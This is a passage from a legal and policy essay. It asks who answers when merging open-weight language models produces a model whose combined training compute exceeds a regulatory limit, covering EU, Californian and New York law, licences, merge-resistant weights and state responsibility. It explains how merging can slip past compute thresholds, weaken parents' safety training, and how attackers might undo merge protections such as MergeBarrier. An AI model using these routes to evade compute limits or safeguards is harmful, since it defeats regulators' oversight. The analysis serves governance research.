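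TNG released R1T2 under the permissive MIT licence. Other merging parties have less choice of licence. If one parent's licence requires extra permission above a certain number of users, the merging party will normally have to pass that condition on, and the Commission doesn't accept such a licence as open source. The open-source exemptions also end when a model has systemic risk. In the tenfold example, D could not qualify for them even though B and C could and D's model contains only theirs.

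Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

TNG reacted to the new rules before any of these powers existed. On the Hugging Face model card, it recommends that EU users of R1T or R1T2 either study the requirements and assess their own compliance, or stop using the model in the EU after 1 August 2025.

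TNG's advice to its users doesn't fit the law very well. The duties that began to apply on 2 August 2025 fall on providers of models, and TNG is a much more likely provider than its users are. R1T2 came out on 2 July 2025, so even its provider should have until August 2027 to comply. In the notice, TNG doesn't name a particular duty or say whether it considers itself the provider. It may have written the notice before it could read the Commission's guidelines, which were adopted on 18 July. Still, the notice is good evidence of uncertainty, because TNG, a German technology company, knew exactly how it had built the model and yet warned users off rather than tell them who was responsible.

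The transition rules cause a further problem for merges made now. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of compliance professionals, notes that it's unclear what someone who modifies an older model must do while the original provider still has until 2027 to comply. A party that merged R1 and V3-0324 today might have to comply at once, before DeepSeek has to produce any documentation that the party could work from.

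### California and New York

The American state laws define the responsible party by who did the training, which makes it easier for D to escape them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The National Law Review describes a "frontier developer" under the law as anyone who has trained, or initiated the training of, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds that this count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have over $500 million in annual revenue.

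Merging could be a material modification, but averaging adds almost no compute to the count. Even if all of the parents' training counted towards the merged model and took it past 10^26 operations, D would not have trained the model or initiated its training in any ordinary sense of those words. SB 53 therefore probably doesn't cover a party that only averages. An evolutionary search is closer to training, and a party that fine-tunes one parent before merging, as the Thai team did, has certainly trained something. But it would be hard to argue that either had trained a frontier model. The question is also unlikely to arise for now, because even the summed count for R1T2 is far below California's threshold.

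New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law firm Davis Polk says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that a frontier developer is a person who has trained one. The compute threshold is again 10^26, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a revenue test identical to California's. A merge without training seems to fall outside this law too. Even if the merged model operated in New York, the law would still cover only someone who had trained it.

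Legislators in both states had considered rules that depended more on a model's origin. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered any model made by using at least 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's first text covered smaller models trained to imitate a larger one if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Neither rule would have covered D, because both applied only if the later developer used a lot of compute, so a law meant to cover merges would have to drop that condition.

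Congress might replace these laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care need not depend on who did the training, so it could in principle cover a party that merges models, depending on the bill's definitions. Neither draft is law. After the November elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue and considers a federal standard possible.

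### Objections to making D answer

Many people who merge models are hobbyists, and it seems harsh to impose a regulator's paperwork on someone who spent an evening combining two files. The EU's rules don't cover people who aren't acting commercially, and they require less documentation from open-source providers. This approach is reasonable for documentation requirements, but it would work badly for a hard compute limit, because a merged model is no less capable when its maker did the work for fun. If a state prohibited models above 10^24 FLOP but exempted hobbyists, anyone who wanted such a model could wait for a hobbyist to publish one. The limit would have to apply to everyone, perhaps with penalties that depend on what the person knew.

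Merging parties that want to comply can also lack the information they need. Endal and colleagues report that modifiers may find it hard to estimate the original model's compute without information from upstream. The Commission's consultation draft dealt with this fairly by applying only to a party that knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the total was above the threshold. D would then have to add up the compute that A, B and C had published, but wouldn't be at fault for figures they had kept secret. But D would benefit from not asking for those figures, so a legislator would probably want to require some minimum level of enquiry.

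#### Sharing the work

Hacker and Holweg would divide the work between the original developer and the modifier. They accept the one-third rule as a baseline but would add "consequence scanning", a structured look at who might be harmed by the change and how. If the scan showed major new risks, the modifier would be a provider however little compute it had used. They note that even a little fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways, so a rule based on compute alone will not catch some dangerous changes. This argument is stronger for merging, which uses almost no compute.

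Under an approach called "federated compliance", the original developer tests the base model in general conditions. The modifier then repeats those tests on the modified model, adds tests for its intended use, and examines the differences. The modifier is responsible for faults that appear only after the modification, and the original developer is responsible for those that were already there. For smaller companies, consequence scanning, codes of conduct and template documents could be enough.

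Hacker and Holweg would use the same comparison to decide who is liable for harm. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, a party that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg want this rule to match the AI Act, so that every new provider under the Act is also a new manufacturer under the directive. If both the original product and the modification contributed to the harm, each party could be liable for all of it, and a small company's liability would not be reduced because of its size.

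This scheme suits open-weight merges in one respect, because B's and C's weights are already public and investigators can use them for comparison, which is the purpose of the voluntary repository of original models that Hacker and Holweg propose. D, or an injured person's expert, can run the same tests on both parents and the merge. A fault in the merge that appears in C's model but not B's points to C, and one that appears in neither parent points to D. But the comparison is less clear than for fine-tuning. A merge can weaken a safeguard that both parents had, or combine one parent's knowledge with the other's lower refusal rate, and each parent would pass the test on its own. It seems right that D should answer for such combinations, since only D was in a position to look for them.

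A proposal from the Commission's Joint Research Centre judges a modified model by how much its behaviour has changed. This would avoid the argument about whose compute counts as the modification, but for a merge it would leave open which parent to compare the model with. On the 2024 competition problems in its model card, R1T2 scored 23 points above V3-0324 but less than 3 points above R1. On a test of how often models invent facts when summarising, its error rate was 5.5 per cent, against 7.7 per cent for the best of its three parents. A workable rule might require a clear difference from every parent. The best merge by Akiba and colleagues would easily meet that rule, while the result for R1T2 would depend on the tests used.

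A behavioural test can identify who should count as the maker of a new model, but D would also need the compute figures to determine whether that model exceeds a compute limit.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, 2025) take a different view of how to divide the work. They criticise the Act for assuming a simple chain from model to system to user when many products combine several models. They think giving one party the main responsibility before release can be useful because it avoids duplicated effort. After release, they want everyone involved to share the information others need to deal with problems. For a merge, that would make D the obvious party to assess the model before release, with A, B and C obliged to help if something went wrong later.

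#### Merging parties out of reach

None of this helps if the authorities can't find D or make D comply. The EU AI Act applies to providers anywhere in the world, but its open-source exemption removes the duty to appoint an EU representative whom the Commission could contact. Someone can upload a merge anonymously and disappear. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but that won't delete copies people have already downloaded.

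Hosting platforms are easier to find. Meyers and colleagues note that the Act barely provides for them, although they could do a lot to monitor risks and pass on information. A platform could ask uploaders to name the parent models and their training compute, and could take down a merge whose declared total was over the limit. That would deal with honest mistakes and careless uploads, but it would do little about someone who lied about the parent models and nothing about someone who never uploaded the merge. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU, but a person who merges two models at home and uses the result privately is outside the Act.

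## Do the developers who released the original weights answer?

When D is anonymous or out of reach, a regulator will probably turn to A, B and C. They are often companies or research groups with a reputation to protect, and D's model consists entirely of their weights. One could hold them responsible because they caused the merged model, could foresee it, or could have prevented it. Which developer is responsible may depend on which of these grounds is used, since A's base model is in both parent models, while B and C each trained only one.

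### Who caused the model to exceed the limit

A did most of the training, but D needed all three to exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP. There would be nothing to merge without A, and the total would stay below the limit if either B or C were missing.

Adding one more parent changes this. Suppose another developer, E, also put 0.9×10^23 FLOP into A's base, and D merged all three models. The total would be 1.12×10^24, and removing B's, C's or E's contribution would still leave 1.03×10^24. Each of those three could truthfully say that D would have exceeded the limit without its help, which A could never say, however many parents there were. One way courts deal with overlapping causes is to ask whether each contribution was substantial, but the case that B's 8 per cent was substantial is weak.

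Causation is also too broad a test for responsibility. The company that sold A its chips was necessary for D's merge too, but nobody would blame it for the merge on that ground alone. D freely chose to combine the files, and courts in many legal systems hold that an independent person's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation unless the earlier party had good reason to expect it.

### What A, B and C could foresee

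A should expect somebody to merge descendants of its model, because merging is common.

A developer can foresee that a merge would exceed the limit by adding up the training compute. A's base leaves 1.5×10^23 FLOP of room, and B's model leaves 0.6×10^23. Merging B's model with another descendant of A's base would therefore exceed the limit if that descendant had more than 0.6×10^23 FLOP of additional training. If C had already published its model and its compute, B could have done this sum before releasing anything. The last developer to publish is in the best position to notice the problem, and that can't be A, because the other developers built on its base.

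Predicting what a merged model will be able to do is much harder. A developer with both parent models could perhaps make a rough guess, since general ability changed smoothly in TNG's experiments. But A releases its base before either parent exists, and B may publish before C has started.

The European Commission reasons that if someone modifies a model with systemic risk using more than a third of the original's training compute, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how the systemic risk will change. It makes this argument only for such large modifications, as part of its case for giving the modifier the systemic-risk duties.

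This reasoning doesn't suit merging, because compute is a poor measure of how predictable a merge's effects are. Averaging weights takes almost no compute, so the reasoning would treat the change as small and predictable and leave the original developers responsible. But the best merge by Akiba and colleagues scored far above its strongest parent. B can't foresee such a jump, because part of it comes from training that somebody else did on data B never saw.

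Foreseeability is therefore a better argument for holding B or C responsible for exceeding a compute limit than for holding them responsible for harm, because they can add up the FLOP before a merge but can't test the merged model until it exists.

### The EU's rule for upstream developers

In the EU, A is the provider of its base model if it places the model on the market there, and its duties concern that model, not D's. B's status is less certain. B used only about 11 per cent as much compute as A, well below the one-third threshold in the Commission's indicative test, so under that test it wouldn't be a provider even of the model it published. The same goes for C.

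A developer outside the EU can also become a provider without offering its model there. It may supply the model elsewhere to a company that builds it into an AI system, such as a chatbot, and sells the system in the EU. The European Commission then counts the original developer as the model's provider, unless that developer has "in a clear and unequivocal way" excluded distribution and use in the EU, including use in systems meant for the EU market. If it has, the company that sells the system becomes the model's provider instead.

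A partial exclusion of the EU market probably won't satisfy the Commission. Meta, for example, withholds the licence for its multimodal Llama 4 models from people and companies based in the EU but lets Europeans use products that contain the models. The models can therefore still reach the EU market through those products, which the Commission wants a developer to prevent.

The Commission's rule covers building a model into a system and doesn't mention building one into another model, as D does. The safer reading is that A's exclusion of the EU protects A in respect of its own model, and that the tests for modifiers determine who provides the merged one. The rule is meant for models that stay intact inside a product, and averaging leaves neither A's model nor B's intact. If the rule were extended by analogy, A's exclusion would make D the provider if D marketed the merge in the EU.

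A licence that bans EU use would presumably fail the Commission's conditions for an open-source licence. So if a regulator later found the exclusion too vague, A would still be a provider and would have lost the open-source exemptions.

### California's vetoed rule on derivatives

California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have gone much further than EU law in holding original developers responsible for what others made of their models. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, set out its definitions. A "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, or one that someone made from a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations of fine-tuning costing over $10 million. The bill also covered four kinds of derivative:

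- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with changes after training that had nothing to do with fine-tuning
- a copy with less than 3×10^25 operations of fine-tuning, at a cost above $10 million
- a copy that someone had combined with other software

The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A party that fine-tuned the model heavily enough became the developer of a new covered model, but a party that changed the weights without fine-tuning them did not. Averaging fits that second description well. So if A's base had been a covered model, A would probably have stayed responsible for D's merge because D used so little compute. The only doubt is whether a mixture of B's and C's models is still a "copy" of A's.

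But a derivative had to come from a covered model. If the limit in the example had been California's, the models from A, B and C would all have been under it, so none would have been covered and D's merge couldn't have been a derivative. Even this bill would have placed no duties on A, B and C when a merge exceeds a limit that its parent models stay under. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a draft from May 2024 would also have covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature dropped that test, which might have covered some merges because of their performance.

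Open-model developers objected mainly that they can't control what strangers do with a file. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that no developer could predict every use of a model, and that a duty to be able to shut models down would make people reluctant to build on one another's work. The sponsors had already narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's own control. The duty of care for derivatives remained, and it was the more serious worry for developers who publish weights because it covered copies they could no longer change. Governor Newsom raised a different objection in his veto message, asking whether the law should be based on a system's actual risks instead of the cost and number of computations needed to develop it.

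California's next law, SB 53, has no equivalent of the rule on derivatives. This fits a wider pattern that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds in state bills up to June 2026, in which the most demanding bills failed while modest ones close to industry practice became law. A federal draft from the same month largely copies the recent state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

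### Compensation for harm in the EU

The Commission's guidelines explicitly don't apply to liability law, so a developer with no obligations under the AI Act may still have to pay for harm. The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that enter the EU market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury, damage to property or loss of private data because of a defective product can claim compensation without proving fault. Exceeding a compute limit doesn't in itself harm anyone, so it doesn't give anyone a claim, and a model far below the limit can still be defective.

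Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made the product defective. B's model might be a component of D's. That is easy to accept for a model like TNG's R1T, which contains whole blocks copied from its parents, but harder for a model made by averaging weights, because no part of B's model survives unchanged. B would have a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product, and that should cover a harmful model merged from two harmless parents.

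Whether D counts as a manufacturer depends on whether the merge is a substantial modification. Unless product-safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it creates or increases a hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in the original manufacturer's risk assessment. If A's risk assessment covers merging, D can argue that the merge was foreseen and so wasn't substantial, which would leave more of the liability with A than if A had never considered merging. Courts could avoid rewarding that oversight by asking what a competent assessor would have foreseen.

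The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes weights for free would probably be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services. If D builds exempt weights into a commercial product, D rather than the university group is liable for their defects.

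National law still governs claims that depend on fault, because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation, including from Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. A new proposal could decide how to divide responsibility between A, B, C and D, but for now a claimant would have to persuade a national court that A or B was careless.

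### Prevention by licence

A, B and C could each forbid, in their licences, the use of their weights in any merge whose total training compute exceeds the limit. Some licences already go further. *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) mentions models under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions. It compares the misuse of such models to *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case in which an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source software licence can infringe copyright.

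The same reasoning may not work for weights, because copyright may not protect numbers that a training process produces automatically. Even if copyright does protect them, the licensor decides whether to enforce the licence. A regulator can't sue D for breaching A's licence, and A has little reason to spend money pursuing a stranger over a public limit.

A could also lose its open-source exemptions in the EU if it banned some merges. The European Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict use in dangerous applications, but it hasn't said whether it would accept a cap on combined compute, which restricts how people change the model whatever they use it for. A law that required A to include the cap should at least let A keep the exemptions.

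### Weights that resist merging

A technical barrier to merging would work without a lawsuit. Li and colleagues designed one, called MergeBarrier, for developers who fine-tune a public base model, as B and C do. It changes the weights so that the model behaves almost exactly as before, but its weights no longer align with those of other models derived from the same base.

Part of the method changes the attention layers, which determine how strongly each word in a text affects the others. These layers multiply two tables of weights, the query weights W_q and the key weights W_k. MergeBarrier multiplies both by the same orthogonal matrix P, which acts like a rotation or a reflection. The changes cancel out:

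(W_q P)(W_k P)ᵀ = W_q P Pᵀ W_kᵀ = W_q W_kᵀ

The changes to the weights no longer cancel once somebody averages them with the weights of a related, unprotected model. If P reversed every sign, for instance, averaging W_q P with the related model's nearly identical W_q would give almost zero. An attacker could easily spot and undo a complete reversal, so Li and colleagues reverse only the directions with the greatest effect. In the model's other main blocks they replace part of the calculation with a polynomial approximation, so that the original weights don't appear in the published file.

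They tested MergeBarrier on three versions of Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned respectively for following instructions, mathematics and programming. They protected one model at a time, merged it with one or both of the others by four common methods, and measured how much of the protected model's skill survived. An unprotected merge of the instruction and mathematics models solved 62.2 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. After they protected the mathematics model, the same merge solved none. The best mathematics score in any merge with the protected model was 13.8 per cent, down from 49.1 without protection. On average across all the tests, unprotected merges scored more than eight times as high as protected ones.

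The protected models lost very little performance on their own. The mathematics model's score fell from 58.8 to 57.9 per cent, the instruction model's fell by less than a tenth of a point, and the programming model's didn't change. Fine-tuning a merge that included a protected model recovered only a little of the skill lost in merging.

In *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, Jang, Kim and colleagues propose another protection, Trap², which is built in during fine-tuning. When D averages two models in equal parts, it halves the changes that B made to the base. Trap² trains B's changes to work at full strength and to fail when someone rescales them. The researchers report that it works for full models and for adapters, which are small files of changes that users add to a shared base. They describe the problem as a "governance gap", because users can recombine published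 weights in ways that get around safety training or licence terms.

#### Why these methods do little for the base developer

A can't protect its base in the same way. If A rotated its weights before publishing them, B and C would both start from the rotated version, so their models would still line up with each other. Rescaling doesn't help either, because the proportions in an average of two descendants add up to one. The average therefore includes A's base in full, and only B's and C's changes shrink.

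The developers who can make their weights hard to merge are therefore the ones who did the least training. Only one of them has to do so to prevent a useful merge of their models. If B protects its model and C doesn't, D can't usefully average the two, but can still merge C's model with another unprotected descendant of A's base.

#### Could a law require them?

The AI LEAD Act, a product-liability bill in the US Senate, might give a claimant grounds to sue. Under the bill's text as reproduced by congress.wiki, a claimant alleging a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced risks that were foreseeable when the developer distributed the product. A merge-resistant version of the same weights looks like such a design, at least for B and C. The bill would also treat a deployer that substantially modifies a system as a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary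 Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, so D wouldn't avoid liability by blaming B.

The technical evidence is too thin to support a general duty. MergeBarrier's main results come from descendants of a single 13-billion-parameter model from 2023. In those tests, the attacker replaced the altered layers with the base model's layers before merging. A more determined attacker might compare the protected weights with the public base, estimate the rotation and reverse it. When an attacker used the base model to decode weights protected by PaRaMS, an earlier defence, the resulting merges scored almost as high as merges of unprotected models. Trap² may fail against a party that copies whole blocks, as TNG did for R1T, because copying doesn't rescale the weights.

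A ruined merge could also still exceed the limit, because D's total would be the same whether or not the model could do arithmetic. Merge-resistant weights remove most of the reason for making such a model, since it would be useless, but they don't make it lawful.

A general duty to make models resist merging would also prevent useful merges, including the Thai team's project, which needed a DeepSeek model that it could merge. A narrower rule seems more defensible, under which a developer whose model is close to the limit could have to consider merge resistance and explain its choice. Independent researchers would first need to test these methods by attacking them on large, recent models.

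### Open release and the lack of a recall

Many companies argue that duties of this kind would discourage open release. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter supporting open weights (discussed in Slater 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). They asked for targeted measures rather than sweeping restrictions, arguing that open models widen access, strengthen competition and give users more control. Masnick (2026) adds in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic, which has published no open weights, did not sign. The letter is good evidence of what the industry wants, and many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome.

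Slater argues, more usefully, that a developer's duties should depend on what it actually knows and controls. One of his examples is California's law on age checks, which, as first passed in 2025, appeared to hold people responsible for the age-check rules just because their code was part of someone else's operating system or application. After open-source groups objected, legislators limited the law to complete consumer products and exempted operating systems and applications whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify them. B's position in D's merge resembles that of the code contributors. The comparison is imperfect, because a missing age check is easier to correct later than the release of a dangerous model.

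However, nobody can take weights back, and Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish. Slater counts the permanence of open-source permission as an advantage because a developer can't cut off everyone who has built on its work, but it also means that A can't withdraw its base from D. A therefore has to take any precautions before release, which is a strong reason to impose duties at that point but a weak reason to hold A responsible later for things it can no longer affect.

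Strict responsibility for every merge would leave A with no safe way to publish. Write L for the limit and C₀ for the base's training compute. If n developers each train the base right up to the limit, a merge of their models exceeds it by:

(n − 1) × (L − C₀)

This is above zero for any base below the limit with two or more descendants. Making the base smaller doesn't help, because it gives each descendant more room to add training. A could be sure of complying only by keeping its weights secret, so the rule would in effect ban open release without the legislator having explicitly chosen to.

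Duties that match what each developer knows would be far less burdensome. A could be required to publish its training compute, so that everyone downstream can count the total correctly. B and C could be required to publish theirs, name their base model, and check before release whether merging their model with an existing related one would exceed the limit. If B knew that C's model was already available and released a model close to the limit without taking any precaution, it would be fair to hold B partly responsible. It would be hard to justify holding A partly responsible unless it had planned the later releases with B and C.

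A legislator who finds even that too risky could set a lower limit for open weights than for models that developers keep to themselves. A would then know the rule before it started training. If the limit for open releases were half the general one, and A, B and C had each done half as much training, D would need to merge thirteen descendants like B's and C's, rather than two, to exceed 10^24 FLOP.

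## Do the states where the models were trained or merged answer?

A state isn't responsible for a merged model merely because somebody made it there. Under the International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when an action or failure to act that is attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The articles were written by a United Nations body of legal experts and aren't a treaty. But the International Court of Justice regards many of them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, and it relied on the articles again in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

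No state has yet promised to keep models under a compute limit, so D's model exceeding 10^24 FLOP does not by itself put the home states of A, B, C or D in breach of any obligation. If all four states joined a treaty with such a limit, each could be responsible for what its own institutions did or for what it let private developers do.

### Public institutes and private companies

Under Article 4, anything a state body does in that capacity counts as an act of the state, whether the body belongs to the central government or to a region. Article 5 adds entities that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they are using that authority. Under Article 7, the conduct of either still counts if it exceeds its powers or disobeys instructions. If a ministry's laboratory published weights against instructions, the release would still be an act of the state under international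 law.

Some open-weight models come from public institutions. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The Falcon models come from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which belongs to the emirate government's Advanced Technology Research Council.

Falcon is probably the easier case. If the institute is part of the emirate's government under local law, its releases are acts of the United Arab Emirates, because Article 4 also covers the governments within a federation. The Swiss institutes are public too, but they have their own legal personality and considerable autonomy, so Switzerland could argue that they aren't organs of the state. A complaining state would gain little from Article 5, since training a language model is hardly an exercise of governmental authority the way issuing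 passports is. Switzerland would then be responsible for the release itself only if it had directed the institutes to make it. A treaty could avoid this argument by counting public research institutes as organs of the state.

Meta's release of Llama 3.1, from which the Thai merge descends, is different because Meta is a private company. As a general principle, private conduct isn't attributable to a state, according to the International Law Commission's (2007) commentary on the articles. Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The control has to extend to the specific operation the complaint is about.

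This test is hard to meet. In the leading case, the International Court of Justice considered US support for the contras, rebels whom the United States financed against Nicaragua's government in the 1980s. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but found that heavy subsidies weren't enough to make everything the rebels did an American act. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test of "overall control" in *Tadić*. The Commission points out that the tribunal was deciding which rules of war applied to an individual's trial. Even the looser test required a state to help plan and supervise operations as well as pay for them.

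A government that gives a start-up free time on a national supercomputer doesn't become responsible for the start-up's training run as if the government had done the training itself. It would if it told the company to train a model above the limit. State ownership alone doesn't make a government responsible either. The International Law Commission cites a case in which a state-owned oil company in Iran seized property and a claims tribunal didn't attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, tribunals did attribute a company's conduct to a state that had used its control to get a particular result. A complaint about a state-owned AI developer would therefore need evidence, such as minutes or orders, that the government wanted the release.

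Government approval of a training run is a harder case, because under the Commission's commentary a state also answers for private conduct it has authorised. Taken literally, that might include every run a regulator approves, but the Commission's examples are of people whom a state recruits as auxiliaries or sends on missions abroad. A company that obtains a permit for its own project is in a different position, and if permits were enough, states would answer directly for most of their regulated industries. The Commission also thinks a state that gives lawful instructions doesn't generally take the risk that somebody will carry them out unlawfully. If a government commissioned C's model and kept it under the limit, D's later merge wouldn't become that government's act.

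Under Article 11, private conduct also counts as the state's if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. The best-known example is the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, which began as the act of militants and became Iran's when its leaders endorsed the occupation and chose to prolong it. If a ministry took over D's merge and published it as the national model, that could be adoption. Praising D in a speech or using the model in government offices probably wouldn't be, though if a treaty banned such use, the use would be a separate breach.

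### Due diligence over private developers

Most of the merges described so far combine models from private companies, so states would usually answer for poor regulation, if they answer at all. The standard is due diligence. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a case Argentina brought over mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them, the International Court of Justice required appropriate rules and a certain level of vigilance in enforcing them against public and private operators. The court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and negotiate with Argentina, but did not find that it had breached its duty to prevent pollution. Similarly, a state could breach a compute treaty by failing to report B's run, even though the run was within the limit.

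The International Court of Justice said in its climate opinion, which isn't binding but carries a lot of weight, that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. This answered some states' argument that they couldn't be responsible for those emissions. The companies' conduct doesn't have to be attributed to the state, because the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate them. Harm alone doesn't make the state responsible; it must have failed to take all the measures within its power to prevent significant harm. What that requires depends on the circumstances.

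Applied to a compute treaty, this standard would require a lot of the states of A, B and C but little of D's. D's state can't be at fault for missing a merge that no state could have detected. Large training runs need a building full of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, and a merge needs neither. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the threshold for reliably detecting a data centre by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and they conclude that finding hidden computing capacity becomes intractable as facilities shrink. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards.

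D's state could still be at fault if it had no law against publishing merges above the limit, or if it ignored a report of such a merge. It could also require hosting platforms in its jurisdiction to check uploads. But the platform may well be in a fifth state, which would then be better placed to act than D's.

#### How far the climate analogy goes

Climate change resembles merging in that many small contributions that each look harmless can together cause harm. The International Court of Justice held that an injured state can bring a claim against one wrongdoer without pursuing all of them. A state can't escape its duty to make reparation just because others also caused the damage. The court rejected some states' argument that responsibility was unworkable because so many countries had contributed over such a long time, noting that scientists can calculate each state's total emissions,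 past and present.

On that reasoning, B's state couldn't defend poor regulation by pointing out that C contributed just as much. The contributions would also be fairly easy to work out. In the deduplicated count, A supplied 83 per cent of the compute, and B and C supplied about 9 per cent each.

But carbon dioxide from one country adds to everyone else's without any further decision, while B's and C's weights exceed the limit together only if someone like D chooses to combine them. Regulating a coal plant therefore prevents a known addition to the total, whereas regulating B's release prevents a merger that may never happen.

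Weights also differ from emissions in that people can reuse them. A tonne of carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere once, but A's 8.5×10^23 FLOP would count in every merge of models built on its base, whoever made it. Developers also don't share a compute budget the way countries share an emissions budget. The world can emit only so much before it passes a given temperature, so one country's emissions leave less room for the others. B's release leaves C as much room under the compute limit as before and reduces only what D can lawfully combine.

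These differences matter more for compensation than for responsibility. The court explained that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act that causes no damage, so B's state would be in breach if it failed to report B's run, even if nobody merged the model. But to obtain compensation, an injured state has to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. As with the original developers, D's free decision weakens that link for the states of A, B and C, though the link might still be sufficient if a state had ignored merges that had become routine.

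The usual remedies would also be hard to apply. A state has to end a continuing breach, which might mean withdrawing a permit or ordering a platform to take the model down. It also has to restore the earlier situation where it can. The court accepted that restoration may be impossible after environmental damage, and it's equally impossible once thousands of people have downloaded a model.

### What the draft treaties would require

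A treaty on compute could give states more precise duties than general due diligence. Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. Each party also "does not engage in or permit" activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, "as described in this Agreement". Article IV applies this to training by barring a state from conducting a run above the limits or permitting any entity in its jurisdiction to do so.

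It isn't clear how strictly to read "permit". If B secretly trained a model above the limit, its state might say that it never permitted the run. Scher and colleagues say they wanted a stronger promise than the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many, and "prevents" in Article I sounds like a guarantee. But Article IV directs a state that discovers a prohibited run to report it and stop it, which suggests that a state that does so at once has done its duty. The due diligence reading seems better to me for a private run that the state couldn't have detected, but a court could reasonably disagree.

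The states of A, B and C would have to report their developers' runs to the treaty's technical body before the runs began, and would comply as long as they reported honestly and waited for approval. The American and Chinese governments would learn of all three runs through their inspectors.

D's state would have nothing to report, because averaging isn't a training run. It wouldn't be in breach of Article I either. Under the draft, AI development is presumed to aim at superintelligence if it is unauthorised and violates the limits in Article IV, but D's merge doesn't violate them. The words "as described in this Agreement" also tie the broad duty in Article I to the activities listed in later articles, and merging isn't among them. All four states could therefore meet all their obligations, with the inspectors fully informed about the parent models, and D could still publish a model that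 embodies more than 10^24 FLOP of training.

#### Released weights

None of the draft's fifteen articles regulates the release of weights. In their notes on Article IV, Scher and colleagues say that it isn't feasible to stop people from using models that developers have already released, but that it is feasible to stop people from making large modifications to them through post-training. Merging is a problem for this argument because it can change a model substantially without any post-training. They also suggest that the United States and China work on standards for open weights and biological and similar risks, but only as a preparatory step outside the treaty.

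Article VIII comes closest. It restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", and bars parties from assisting prohibited research by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues wrote this list with work split between countries in mind, such as a company in one jurisdiction hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. They want each state to answer for the part that happens on its territory. The situation of A, B, C and D is very similar, but the rule covers only research. Publishing a new merging recipe designed to get around the limit might fall under it. Publishing B's weights, or applying a formula that has been public for years, probably doesn't.

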